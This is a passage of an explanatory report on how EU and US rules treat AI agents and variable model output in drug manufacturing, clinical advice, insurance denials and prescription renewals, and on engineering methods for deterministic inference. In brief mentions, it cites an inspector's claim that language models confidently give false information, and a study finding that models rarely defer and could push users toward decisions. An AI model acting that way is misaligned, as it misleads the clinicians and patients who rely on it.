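Checking outputs one at a time can miss errors that show up only as a pattern. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug maker used a tool that read reports of deviations, meaning departures from approved procedures, and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every proposal because each one looked reasonable. Several months of results, sorted by site, showed that the tool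 had never rated a deviation at one site above medium. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model rated deviations low or medium when it did not find words such as "sterile", including some that should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. Determinism would not have prevented the error, since a deterministic model would have underrated the same deviations every time.

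### The revision of Annex 22

The consultation ran from July 7 to October 7, 2025, and drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency's notes of a February meeting with industry associations (EMA, 2026). The associations asked there for a more flexible approach that might allow language models in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework, and the regulators replied that they had no position yet. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, had made a similar request in its response to the consultation.

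By May, the drafters were openly considering whether to give up determinism as the dividing line. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafting group had to decide whether the text could judge models by their effect on patients and product quality, and by how far the manufacturer can reduce the risk, instead of by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. Under that approach, an inspector could reach different conclusions about the same language model at two factories, depending on what it did at each.

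The EMA held a workshop on the question on June 30 and July 1, 2026, with one day open to experts and one closed day for the drafting group. The event's web page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions. Many are about guardrails, which are controls around a model that block or flag bad output. The EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and what should happen when they fail. It asked what evidence would justify relying on them, and whether they would keep working after a vendor updated the model. It also asked how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to AI whatever the safeguards.

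The speakers came largely from industry, which wants more freedom. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) shows that speakers from three industry bodies, EFPIA, PDA and ISPE, were to lead all six topics. These speakers know the factories well, and regulators met alone on the second day to assess what they had heard. The EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but it does not seem to have published one, or a revised draft, by early December.

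In February the EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, give early 2027 as the publication date. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the inspectors to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft on November 4. The July 2025 exclusion is the regulators' only published proposal until a new text appears, and it may change.

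The United States has no equivalent exclusion for drug factories. Drapeau contrasts Annex 22 with draft guidance from January 2025, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a seven-step assessment of whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. The FDA has also acted against careless use of AI without needing an AI-specific rule. In April 2026, it sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit, the department that must approve them. The letter cited an existing rule on that unit's duties.

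### Advice that a clinician can check

In patient care, the FDA's main question is whether software is a medical device. If it is, the manufacturer may need FDA authorization before selling it. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion.

Software must meet four conditions to avoid regulation as a device:

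1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Small differences in what software does can determine whether it is regulated as a medical device. In the FDA's examples, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, and software that analyzes it is a device. A program may suggest an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, but it becomes a device if it also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. A program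 that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can go unregulated, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't.

The prediction for the next 24 hours doesn't meet the conditions because a clinician may have no time to check it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth condition, as an obstacle to independent review, rather than under the third. The law firm adds that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

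The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA still considers a specific directive to fail the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the change reflects the administration's policy of deregulation and innovation, including in generative AI.

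Determinism is not one of the four conditions. Suppose a doctor asks an agent about a patient with high blood pressure and failing kidneys. The agent reads the latest laboratory results and a guideline, and recommends a lower dose of the patient's tablets. On another run, it might consult a different guideline and recommend a different drug. Both runs could meet the conditions if the doctor could check each recommendation. But if the agent changed the prescription itself, it would replace the doctor's judgment and no longer qualify for the exclusion.

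A doctor can check a recommendation without knowing what caused it. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should provide a plain-language account of its methods, data sources, validation and limitations, along with information specific to the patient. With the kidney result and the guideline, the doctor can judge whether the lower dose is right even if the agent's stated reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. Regulation B is harder for an agent to meet, because the reasons a US lender gives must describe the factors the lender actually considered. But the FDA's condition does much less to help someone who later investigates why the agent gave bad advice.

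The FDA's guidance covers software for professionals and leaves important cases open. Covington notes that it does not address AI or tools for patients. One of the FDA's examples is software that drafts a report from a radiologist's findings, with a specific diagnostic recommendation, for the radiologist to revise and finalize. A language model could do this job, but the FDA does not mention language models.

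### Devices that change, and generative devices

Models change often, but if an agent is a device, a significant change to it normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A 2022 law lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application and then make the changes the plan describes without another submission. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

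The plan can cover automatic updates, provided that the device keeps its intended use and stays within the limits the FDA has authorized. Draft Annex 22, by contrast, would exclude models that learn during use from critical work. An agent's developer may still find the FDA plan hard to write, because it would have to specify the effects of replacing a company's language model with a later version that no one has seen. Specifying in advance that an image model will retrain on scans from more hospitals is fairly easy by comparison.

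A change plan also does not cover variation between runs of an unchanged model. In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed how to evaluate and monitor generative devices over their lifetime. At a second meeting, in November 2025, it considered generative devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had authorized at the time. The committee gives advice and cannot make rules. The FDA does not appear to have published any device guidance specifically for agents, or to have said that a device must give identical output. It usually requires the manufacturer to show either reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

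### Records and signatures

Agents that work with drug-making or clinical-trial records in the United States come under 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's 1997 regulation on electronic records and signatures. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time of every operator entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not hide what was there before, and the company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record.

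Part 11's audit trail requirement covers changes to records more clearly than the decisions behind them. If an agent changes a tablet's recorded weight from 198 to 200 mg, the audit trail must preserve both numbers. But the requirement does not clearly call for a record of the documents the agent read before deciding that 200 mg was acceptable, so an inspector could establish exactly what the agent changed without learning why.

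Part 11 also requires companies to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance". That phrase is closer in meaning to steady quality than to identical output, much like the consistency requirement in the EU's AI Act. Part 11 separately calls for checks, where appropriate, that enforce the permitted sequence of steps. For instance, the software could block the release of a batch until someone had entered its laboratory results. A company could put such a check around an agent without making the agent follow the same path every time.

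An agent can't provide the signature that many records need. Under Part 11, each electronic signature must belong to one individual, and nobody else may use it. An agent that signed with a manager's password would break this rule even if its decision was correct. The signed record must also show the person's name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

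The FDA announced in 2003 that it would not normally enforce some parts of Part 11, including its specific requirements for validation and audit trails. The underlying rules about drug records still apply, and inspectors use them to cite companies whose data could have been altered without trace. Europe is moving toward stricter requirements. The package that included Annex 22 also contained revisions of Annex 11 and the GMP guide's chapter on documentation, and GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide* describes new provisions on audit trails, electronic records and electronic signatures.

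Hospitals and health insurers have a broader but vaguer duty under the security rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They must have ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic health information, and must give each user a unique identity. These systems should therefore log when an agent opens a patient's chart, preferably under the agent's own identity. If the agent used a doctor's account, the log would wrongly show that the doctor had opened the chart.

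HIPAA is meant to protect privacy, and it does not list what a log must contain. A log showing that an agent opened a chart at 10:42 would help establish who had seen the patient's data, but it would not show which dose the agent recommended or which laboratory result it used. The law requires organizations to keep certain security documentation for six years, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes raw logs.

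### Denials of insurance coverage

US rules on health insurance are the most explicit about who must make a decision. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover about half of people in Medicare, must have a physician or another suitable health professional review a request before denying it as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must have expertise in the relevant field, and the notice to the patient must state the specific reasons for the denial.

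In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare explained how these rules apply to AI. A plan may use an algorithm to help make a coverage decision, but it must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency's example was software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Suppose the blood pressure patient has a stroke and an agent predicts 14 days of rehabilitation. The plan can't use that prediction as its reason to end coverage on day 14. It has to establish that the patient no longer needs that level of care.

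The agency also came close to requiring one kind of determinism. Plans must publish any internal criteria they use to decide coverage, and the agency warned that AI must not change those criteria over time or apply hidden ones. An agent that required two failed drug treatments on one run and three on the next would be hard to reconcile with this warning. The criteria must stay fixed, but the agent's wording and the order of its lookups can vary.

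Several states have added their own restrictions. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires that a licensed physician or other competent professional make any decision to deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. The insurer's AI tool must use the patient's own clinical information, and regulators must be able to inspect it. Related provisions entitle the treating doctor to a clear explanation of the denial and the name of the professional responsible for it. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited automated systems from making an adverse decision, wholly or partly, in medical necessity reviews. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

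These laws restrict refusals much more than approvals. An insurer could generally let an agent approve a scan without human involvement, but not refuse one. An agent that varied between runs might therefore do limited direct harm, because at worst it would send some cases to a reviewer unnecessarily and approve others too readily. This depends on the reviewer judging each case independently. If the reviewer simply accepts the agent's recommendation, whether the patient is refused may depend on the run, even though a physician signs the refusal.

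### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a clinician approving each decision. The state announced its agreement with Doctronic, the company behind the system, in January 2026. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular state rules for a limited time while a company tries out a product and reports the results.

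The patient must already have a prescription for the drug. The system asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a physician. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers subject to abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they take effect. The company carries malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions.

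These safeguards limit the possible harm and provide some evidence of quality, but 250 cases are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if the physicians found no mistakes in a class, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 bad renewals in every 1,000, by the same calculation as for the cracked tablets. Later monitoring would have to detect rarer errors.

The publicly announced terms do not require the system to give the same answer to the same patient every time. Variation could matter because patients may try again after a refusal. Suppose the system wrongly renews a risky prescription on 2% of attempts. If a patient could make five independent attempts, the chance of at least one wrong renewal would be almost 10% (1 − 0.98^5). Sending every refused request to a physician, and blocking further attempts until the physician had seen it, would remove this added risk without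 making the system deterministic.

The trial's standing under federal law is less clear. The exclusion for decision support covers software that advises professionals, and this system deals directly with patients. Utah can relax its own rules on medical practice, but it can't decide whether the FDA regards the software as a device.

| Rule | Identical output? | Record? | Reasons? | Human decision? | Binding? |
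|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: draft Annex 22 (drug manufacturing) | Yes, in critical uses | Tests, changes and some human reviews | Features behind test results | Depends on testing; staff check language models in noncritical work | No, still a draft |
| US: FDA decision-support exclusion | No | No | A basis the clinician can review | Clinician decides | Yes, but the guidance is not |
| US: FDA change control plans | No | Planned changes and how to test them | No | No | Yes, once authorized |
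| US: 21 CFR Part 11 | No | Creation, change and deletion of records | No | An individual must sign where a signature is required | Yes, with limited enforcement |
| US: HIPAA security rule | No | Activity in systems with health data | No | No | Yes |
| US: Medicare Advantage | No, but criteria must be public and stable | No specific log of AI use | Yes, for denials | Yes, for medical-necessity denials | Yes |
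| California: AI in coverage reviews | No | Tool open to inspection | Yes, for denials | Yes, to deny, delay or modify care | Yes |
| Utah: prescription-renewal trial | Not in the announced terms | Reports to the state | Not in the announced terms | First 250 renewals in each class, and referred cases | By agreement with the state |

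## The case for keeping variable models out of critical decisions

Draft Annex 22 is the best-known expression of the broader view that a system that may answer the same question differently tomorrow should not make decisions that can seriously harm someone. People who hold this view may still accept automating those decisions with programmed rules and frozen classifiers, and some would let language models help write the rules.

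### Why variation matters

A test result describes the system in use only if that system still behaves as it did in the test. Drapeau doubts that the exclusion in Annex 22 will survive, but he explains this reasoning well. A drug maker that validates a system is claiming that its earlier evidence still applies because the current system is closely enough connected to the one it tested. Banks have the same concern. FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, part of a framework for governing AI in finance, warns that testing and quality assurance are harder when a system gives different answers to the same query.

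Variable models are hardest to test on specific dangerous cases. Suppose an agent overlooks a patient's drug allergy on 2% of its runs. A tester who tries the case once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once (1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95). With deterministic software, one run shows what will happen every time that exact case comes up.

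Determinism helps less with estimating the overall error rate. If a tester draws 1,000 cases at random and runs each once, the share of wrong answers estimates that rate equally well for a variable system and a deterministic one, provided the system and the mix of cases don't change. Drapeau points out that drug makers already validate biological assays whose results vary, by measuring the variation and keeping it within limits. The testing argument for determinism is therefore strongest where a single known error would be intolerable.

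Another argument is that like cases should be treated alike. The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge from the bench after he decided a child custody case by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, compare language models to this judge. They took 500 US appeals cases on which the judges had split two to one, and asked each of three models 20 times who should win, with the temperature set to zero. Claude 3.5's answer varied on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o's on 43% and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4%.

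Those models are now old, and the researchers chose hard questions. But a legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed only in the weight given to the same arguments. A reviewer who saw only one answer from each pair would have had no reason to object to it.

Chance matters more when people compete for something scarce. *Street-Level AI* (2025) examined how language models would prioritize households for homelessness services. It reports that two runs of the same model could rank the same households very differently when the model had no explicit information about their risks. A household could lose its place even if nothing about it had changed.

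Random variation can also hide discrimination. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of automated decisions on consumer complaints, distinguishes profiling, where the decision depends on who the customer seems to be, from arbitrariness, where it depends on wording, the order of the options or chance. Both produce different outcomes for the same facts, so auditors who don't separate them can't tell which one they have found.

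Arbitrary decisions are also hard to contest. If a bank tells the furniture importer that it held the payment because the payee was new, the importer can show that it paid the same firm in 2019 under an earlier name, or argue that the rule is bad. If the model would have returned "dismiss" on most runs with the same facts, the importer may have no mistake to point to and can only ask the bank to run the model again.

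The last argument applies only to errors that nobody notices in time. A bank can often release a payment it wrongly held, but a patient may swallow a bad tablet before anyone finds the fault. Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting of Annex 22, made this case at an industry conference in December 2025. According to a summary in *Innovation and Regulation* that no regulator has vetted (McGhee, 2026), he said that language models confidently give false information and that their training leads them to answer even when they lack the information. His working group was considering defining its concern as uses with high impact and low detectability.

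### Rules and frozen classifiers

The simplest substitute for an agent is a decision table, which lists combinations of conditions and the result for each. An invented table for payment alerts might look like this:

| Rule | Sanctions match? | New payee? | More than three times the usual amount? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Either | Either | Escalate |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Escalate |
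| 3 | No | Yes | No | Investigate |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Investigate |
| 5 | No | No | No | Dismiss |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and a program can confirm that the table covers each exactly once. The importer's $48,000 payment to a new payee falls under rule 2.

A rule engine is software that applies many rules and settles conflicts between them. The engine described in *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) first checks that the data is complete and recent, then finds the rules that match. If they conflict, a rejection required by regulation outranks a block based on risk, which outranks a business approval. The engine uses saved versions of outside lists and thresholds, and records which rule applied, the evidence for it and the version number. An auditor who later applies the same version to the same facts should get the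 same result.

Rules can't detect a crack in a photograph of a tablet, so a frozen classifier, such as the tablet factory's image model, does this instead. *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026) notes that the AI systems already making automated decisions in drug factories are mostly deterministic models of this kind.

A classifier can also return "undecided" and leave the case to a person. Suppose it estimates the probability that each tablet is sound. The factory might accept tablets that score 0.98 or more, reject those that score 0.02 or less, and send the rest to inspectors. If 1% of 100,000 tablets fall in the middle, inspectors have 1,000 to examine. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 98% of the tablets that score 0.98 are sound.

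Language models have no equally dependable way to decline. Drapeau notes that the probability a model assigns to its next words does not measure whether the statement is true. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how models and people allocate donor kidneys. It found that the models rarely deferred, and it warned that they could push users toward a decision where people would hesitate.

### Using language models only to draft rules

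Writing rules by hand is slow, and language models can speed it up without taking part in the decisions. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes the method in detail. Its example starts with a sentence from an expenses policy: "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt."

1. People define the terms a rule may use and write test cases with known answers. Here a rule may refer only to claims and their amounts, and may conclude only that a claim needs a receipt. The model does not see the test cases.
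2. The language model turns the sentence into a rule in a formal language.
3. A checking program rejects the draft if it breaks the language's grammar or reaches a conclusion outside the permitted one. Otherwise the program runs the draft on the test cases in a copy of the system, and reports any that fail, including any that passed before.
4. If the draft fails, the model receives the checker's message and tries again. It gets at most three attempts, and the process stops early if the same message comes back twice in a row.
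5. An expert reads a draft that has passed, and adopts, edits or refuses it.
6. The rule engine applies the adopted rule to real claims. The language model has no further role, so replacing it with another model would not change any decision.

In all five trials, the model produced a rule that passed all six hidden cases, three times at the first attempt and twice after one repair. The wording of the error messages made a large difference. The model fixed its mistake at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message named the correction.

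These are small tests of simple policies, and Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a draft can pass every test case and still be wrong where no case covers it. If the model wrote "500 or more" instead of "above 500", for example, only a claim for exactly 500 francs would expose the error. The expert in step 5 might catch it, but that becomes harder as the number of rules grows. In another test, language models reviewed sets of 64 rules that included one that could never apply, and they noticed it in only 2 or 3 of 10 sets. Conventional checking programs found every structural fault of this kind, but they can't check whether a rule matches the policy's meaning.

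Errors can also enter before the drafting starts. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a similar process for long policy documents, in which software first splits the text into passages and filters out those that seem to contain no obligation. The filters save money but may miss obligations that lack an explicit cue or span several bullet points, and a missing rule is harder for an expert to notice than a badly written one.

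The method is already in use for medical research. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help turn clinical guidelines into executable rules, then checked the rules with structural audits, examples from the guidelines and the researchers' own review. The finished rules run without a language model, so the same patient data always produces the same recommendation. However, a language model still extracts that data from the patient's written record. If it records a symptom on one run and misses it on the next, the rules may produce different recommendations. To exclude variable models altogether, a hospital would have to collect the data on structured forms or have staff enter it.

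### Objections to fixed software

A deterministic system can repeat an error indefinitely, for example by underrating every serious deviation at a packaging site. Its defenders can reply that a consistent error is easier to correct once somebody finds it. If rule 3 in the payment table is wrong, the bank can correct it and search its records for every alert the rule decided. The bank cannot trace an agent's random errors this way. Until somebody finds a consistent error, though, it affects every case of the same kind and may harm the same patients or customers repeatedly.

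Deterministic systems may also give opposite answers to almost identical inputs. da Silveira, Olivera and colleagues observe in *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* that even minor changes to a language model's input can greatly change its output. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, language models rewrote complaints as different personas. For the model that returned probabilities, the persona accounted for only an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the particular paraphrase, the order of the options and noise. Removing the noise would leave the other sources in place.

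Rules have sharp boundaries too, such as requiring a receipt for claims over 500 francs. But people can know this boundary in advance and argue about where it should be. A frozen classifier's boundary is harder to defend. Two photographs of the same tablet are never identical in every pixel, so the same tablet may get different verdicts even if the classifier always gives identical output for identical input.

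The most serious objection to the whole approach is that rules miss what their writers did not foresee. The payment table takes no account of the importer's note about a spring order, just as the scorecard did not. The best reply is that a rule system can detect some of its own gaps. The rule language that Handschuh and colleagues use treats a missing fact as unknown by default, and a workflow can pass such a case to a person. This catches missing information but not a fact that nobody thought to ask about. It also limits how much work the system can save, because unusual cases and free text go back to staff.

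### The industry's case against Annex 22

Drug makers and their associations mostly accept that language models need strict controls, but object to a blanket exclusion. In its formal comments of October 2025, ISPE asked the drafters to allow models with variable output, including language models, in critical work if a manufacturer had rigorously evaluated them and justified the risk. It argued that dividing all uses into critical and noncritical is too simple because risk comes in degrees. It also complained that the draft doesn't define "direct impact" on patients or products, so cautious companies might avoid AI even where the annex would allow it.

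*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a position paper from IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug companies, calls the draft's wording very prescriptive and restrictive. It adds that regulators may hold digital tools to higher standards than they hold people because they are less familiar with the tools.

The comparison with people is the industry's most developed argument. In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, written for ISPE's blog in a personal capacity, Bogdan Klimas points out that trained staff don't always make the same decision from the same facts either. Klimas proposes treating a variable model partly like an employee. The manufacturer would validate the surrounding software as usual, but would also define acceptable performance for the model, test it on a set of difficult cases, monitor it and retest it periodically.

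Klimas cites the inspection of injectable drugs for visible defects as a precedent. Human inspectors miss some defects, and they miss different ones on different days. In the Knapp method, inspectors examine the same containers repeatedly to establish how often they reject each one. A factory may then use a machine that performs at least as well as the inspectors. Klimas compares the exclusion of variable models to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which limited early motor vehicles to 2 or 4 miles per hour.

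The precedent supports his argument about measurement, but the comparison with people has limits, some of which he concedes. He writes that unexpected behavior in AI can be more abrupt and systemic than human error. A tired inspector affects one shift, while a faulty update to a shared model could simultaneously affect every factory that uses it. He also accepts that irreversible batch-release decisions, and fully autonomous controls with no independent check, may have to remain off limits.

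The drafters have said less in public. According to McGhee's summary, Alstrup described three options: keep the exclusion and accept the harm to innovation, allow language models with human review, or allow them with technical guardrails. He doubts human review because people become less vigilant when the output they check is usually right. IFPMA acknowledges the same risk but thinks training and clear responsibility can help. Alstrup also presented a principle from the revision of Annex 11, that new technology should not increase overall risk. Under this principle, the manufacturer must show that the proposed controls work.

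Bechmann and Albrechtsen offer the most concrete proposal for such controls. They would check inputs before they reach the model, compare answers from separate copies of the model, and send uncertain cases to people. They also suggest having a second language model review the first, but warn that the two may share weaknesses. Their article describes a framework but reports no trial of it, so it leaves open whether anyone can demonstrate that guardrails are effective, a question EMA put to its workshop in June. The agency also asked whether building guardrails could require such disproportionate effort that manufacturers should not use generative AI at all for some critical functions.

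### Variability or opacity

A manufacturer might meet the draft's literal test without addressing most of these concerns. Bechmann and Albrechtsen describe two ways to do this. The manufacturer can configure the language model to respond deterministically, or store each answer and return it whenever the same input comes up again. With the second method, the first answer may still have been a matter of chance, and if it was wrong, the system will repeat it indefinitely.

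Drapeau argues that the main difficulty in approving language models is the combination of variable output with several kinds of opacity, rather than variable output alone. A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. It also has to deal with unreliable explanations and confidence scores, and with updates that the vendor doesn't announce.

The manufacturer could avoid unannounced changes by running a frozen copy of the model on its own machines, and suitable settings could make the outputs repeatable. Neither step would reveal the training data or make the model's explanations reliable. The image classifier that the draft allows is also opaque, since nobody can read a decision rule from its millions of parameters. But the factory can keep its test photographs out of the training set, calibrate the classifier's scores, and check whether they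 depend on the crack or on a shadow.

In the draft, determinism therefore partly stands in for these other kinds of evidence. Making a language model repeatable would resolve the concerns about retesting a known case and treating identical cases identically, but it would give an inspector little assurance about the next case, which will differ from every case in the test.

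## The case for making the agent itself repeatable

Some engineers think a language model doesn't have to give different answers to the same input. They attribute most of the variation to how people configure and run the model, and believe engineers can remove it like any other fault. A bank could then validate an agent much as it validates a scorecard, and a different result on a test case would mean that someone had changed the model, the instructions, the data or the machines.

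*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues for this view. It rejects the idea that small numerical differences can be dismissed because the systems are probabilistic anyway, calling this "defeatism." The essay is about reproducible research and training, not regulation, but its results apply to any agent whose owner controls the machines it runs on.

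### Random choice of words

The model calculates a score for each possible next token, or fragment of text, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the invented example of a support agent that receives a refund request and has four options, each treated as a single token for simplicity. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. The software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. If it then picks an option at random according to these probabilities, the agent will do something other than look up the order on more than a third of runs.

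The model divides the scores by the temperature before this step. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 45%.

The simplest way to make an agent more repeatable is to set its temperature to zero, which usually means it always takes the most likely token. This can make the agent perform worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 problems from real software projects. One agent using DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at the temperature the model's developers suggest, but 20.4% at zero. With another model, Devstral-2, the setting made almost no difference (63.5% and 63.8%). An organization would therefore have to test the effect on its own task.

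Another remedy keeps the random draw but makes it repeatable. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. This avoids the loss of quality, but the decision on a borderline case depends on which seed the bank happened to choose. The bank would need to fix the seed in advance, because staff could otherwise keep trying seeds until they got the decision they wanted.

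### Rounding and server load

Neither remedy is enough, because the scores themselves can change between runs. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can affect a sum. Thinking Machines Lab gives this example:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 is lost to rounding. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

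Rounding alone doesn't make a system's output vary, because the same additions in the same order always give the same result. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time. The lab found that the changing order in which the chip's many processors finish, though often blamed, isn't the main cause of the variation.

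The main cause is that a server processes requests from many users in a batch and divides up the additions according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processors. Suppose the chip must add 1000, 4, 4 and 4 for one request and can keep only three significant digits. (These numbers are invented.) If this is the only request, the chip splits the sum so that both processors have work. One adds 1000 and 4 and rounds the result to 1000, while the other adds 4 and 4 to get 8. The total, 1008, rounds to 1010. If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers one at a time. Each 4 is lost to rounding, so the total is 1000.

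The furniture importer's alert could therefore lead to slightly different token scores on a busy Monday than on a quiet Sunday, even if the bank had changed nothing. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City". When the company made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

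Changes in wording are much more common than changes in the answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. Accuracy stayed at about 94%, so an organization that tracked only average accuracy would have missed the changes.

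### How one token redirects a run

Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a small difference tends to grow. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then in batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost nothing matched after the first difference.

The difference can spread to an agent's actions. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero, both asked to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

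The same thing could happen with the importer's payment. A run that begins "Let me check the payee" might send the payee's name to the sanctions tool, while one that begins "Let me check the customer" might send the importer's.

Setting the temperature to zero only delays when two runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview, it moved the typical first difference from the 5th token to the 56th, which is still very early in an agent's run.

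### Calculations that ignore batch size

Engineers can remove the effect of server load by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The software then can't use the fastest arrangement for each batch, so it runs more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the ordinary method and 55 seconds with the new one, or 42 after some improvement.

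SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, soon added the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, in which the ordinary mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs per test and the deterministic mode produced only one. The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster of its three versions. It also accepts a seed for each request, so users can get repeatable output at temperatures above zero.

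These tests used a small model on one chip, and the slowdown can be much larger in other setups. Gond and colleagues ran a batch of 11 requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use the slower calculation, and its speed fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over four chips and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the ordinary modes, although some of the worst results came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

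Researchers found several methods in 2026 that need less computation. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then recalculates recent tokens in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the work further by checking only when the most likely candidates for the next token are nearly tied.

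Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy requests. Their system, CoRun, processed 15% to 324% more text in a given time than vLLM's deterministic mode. It suits busy servers, because a quiet server does most of its work on dummy requests.

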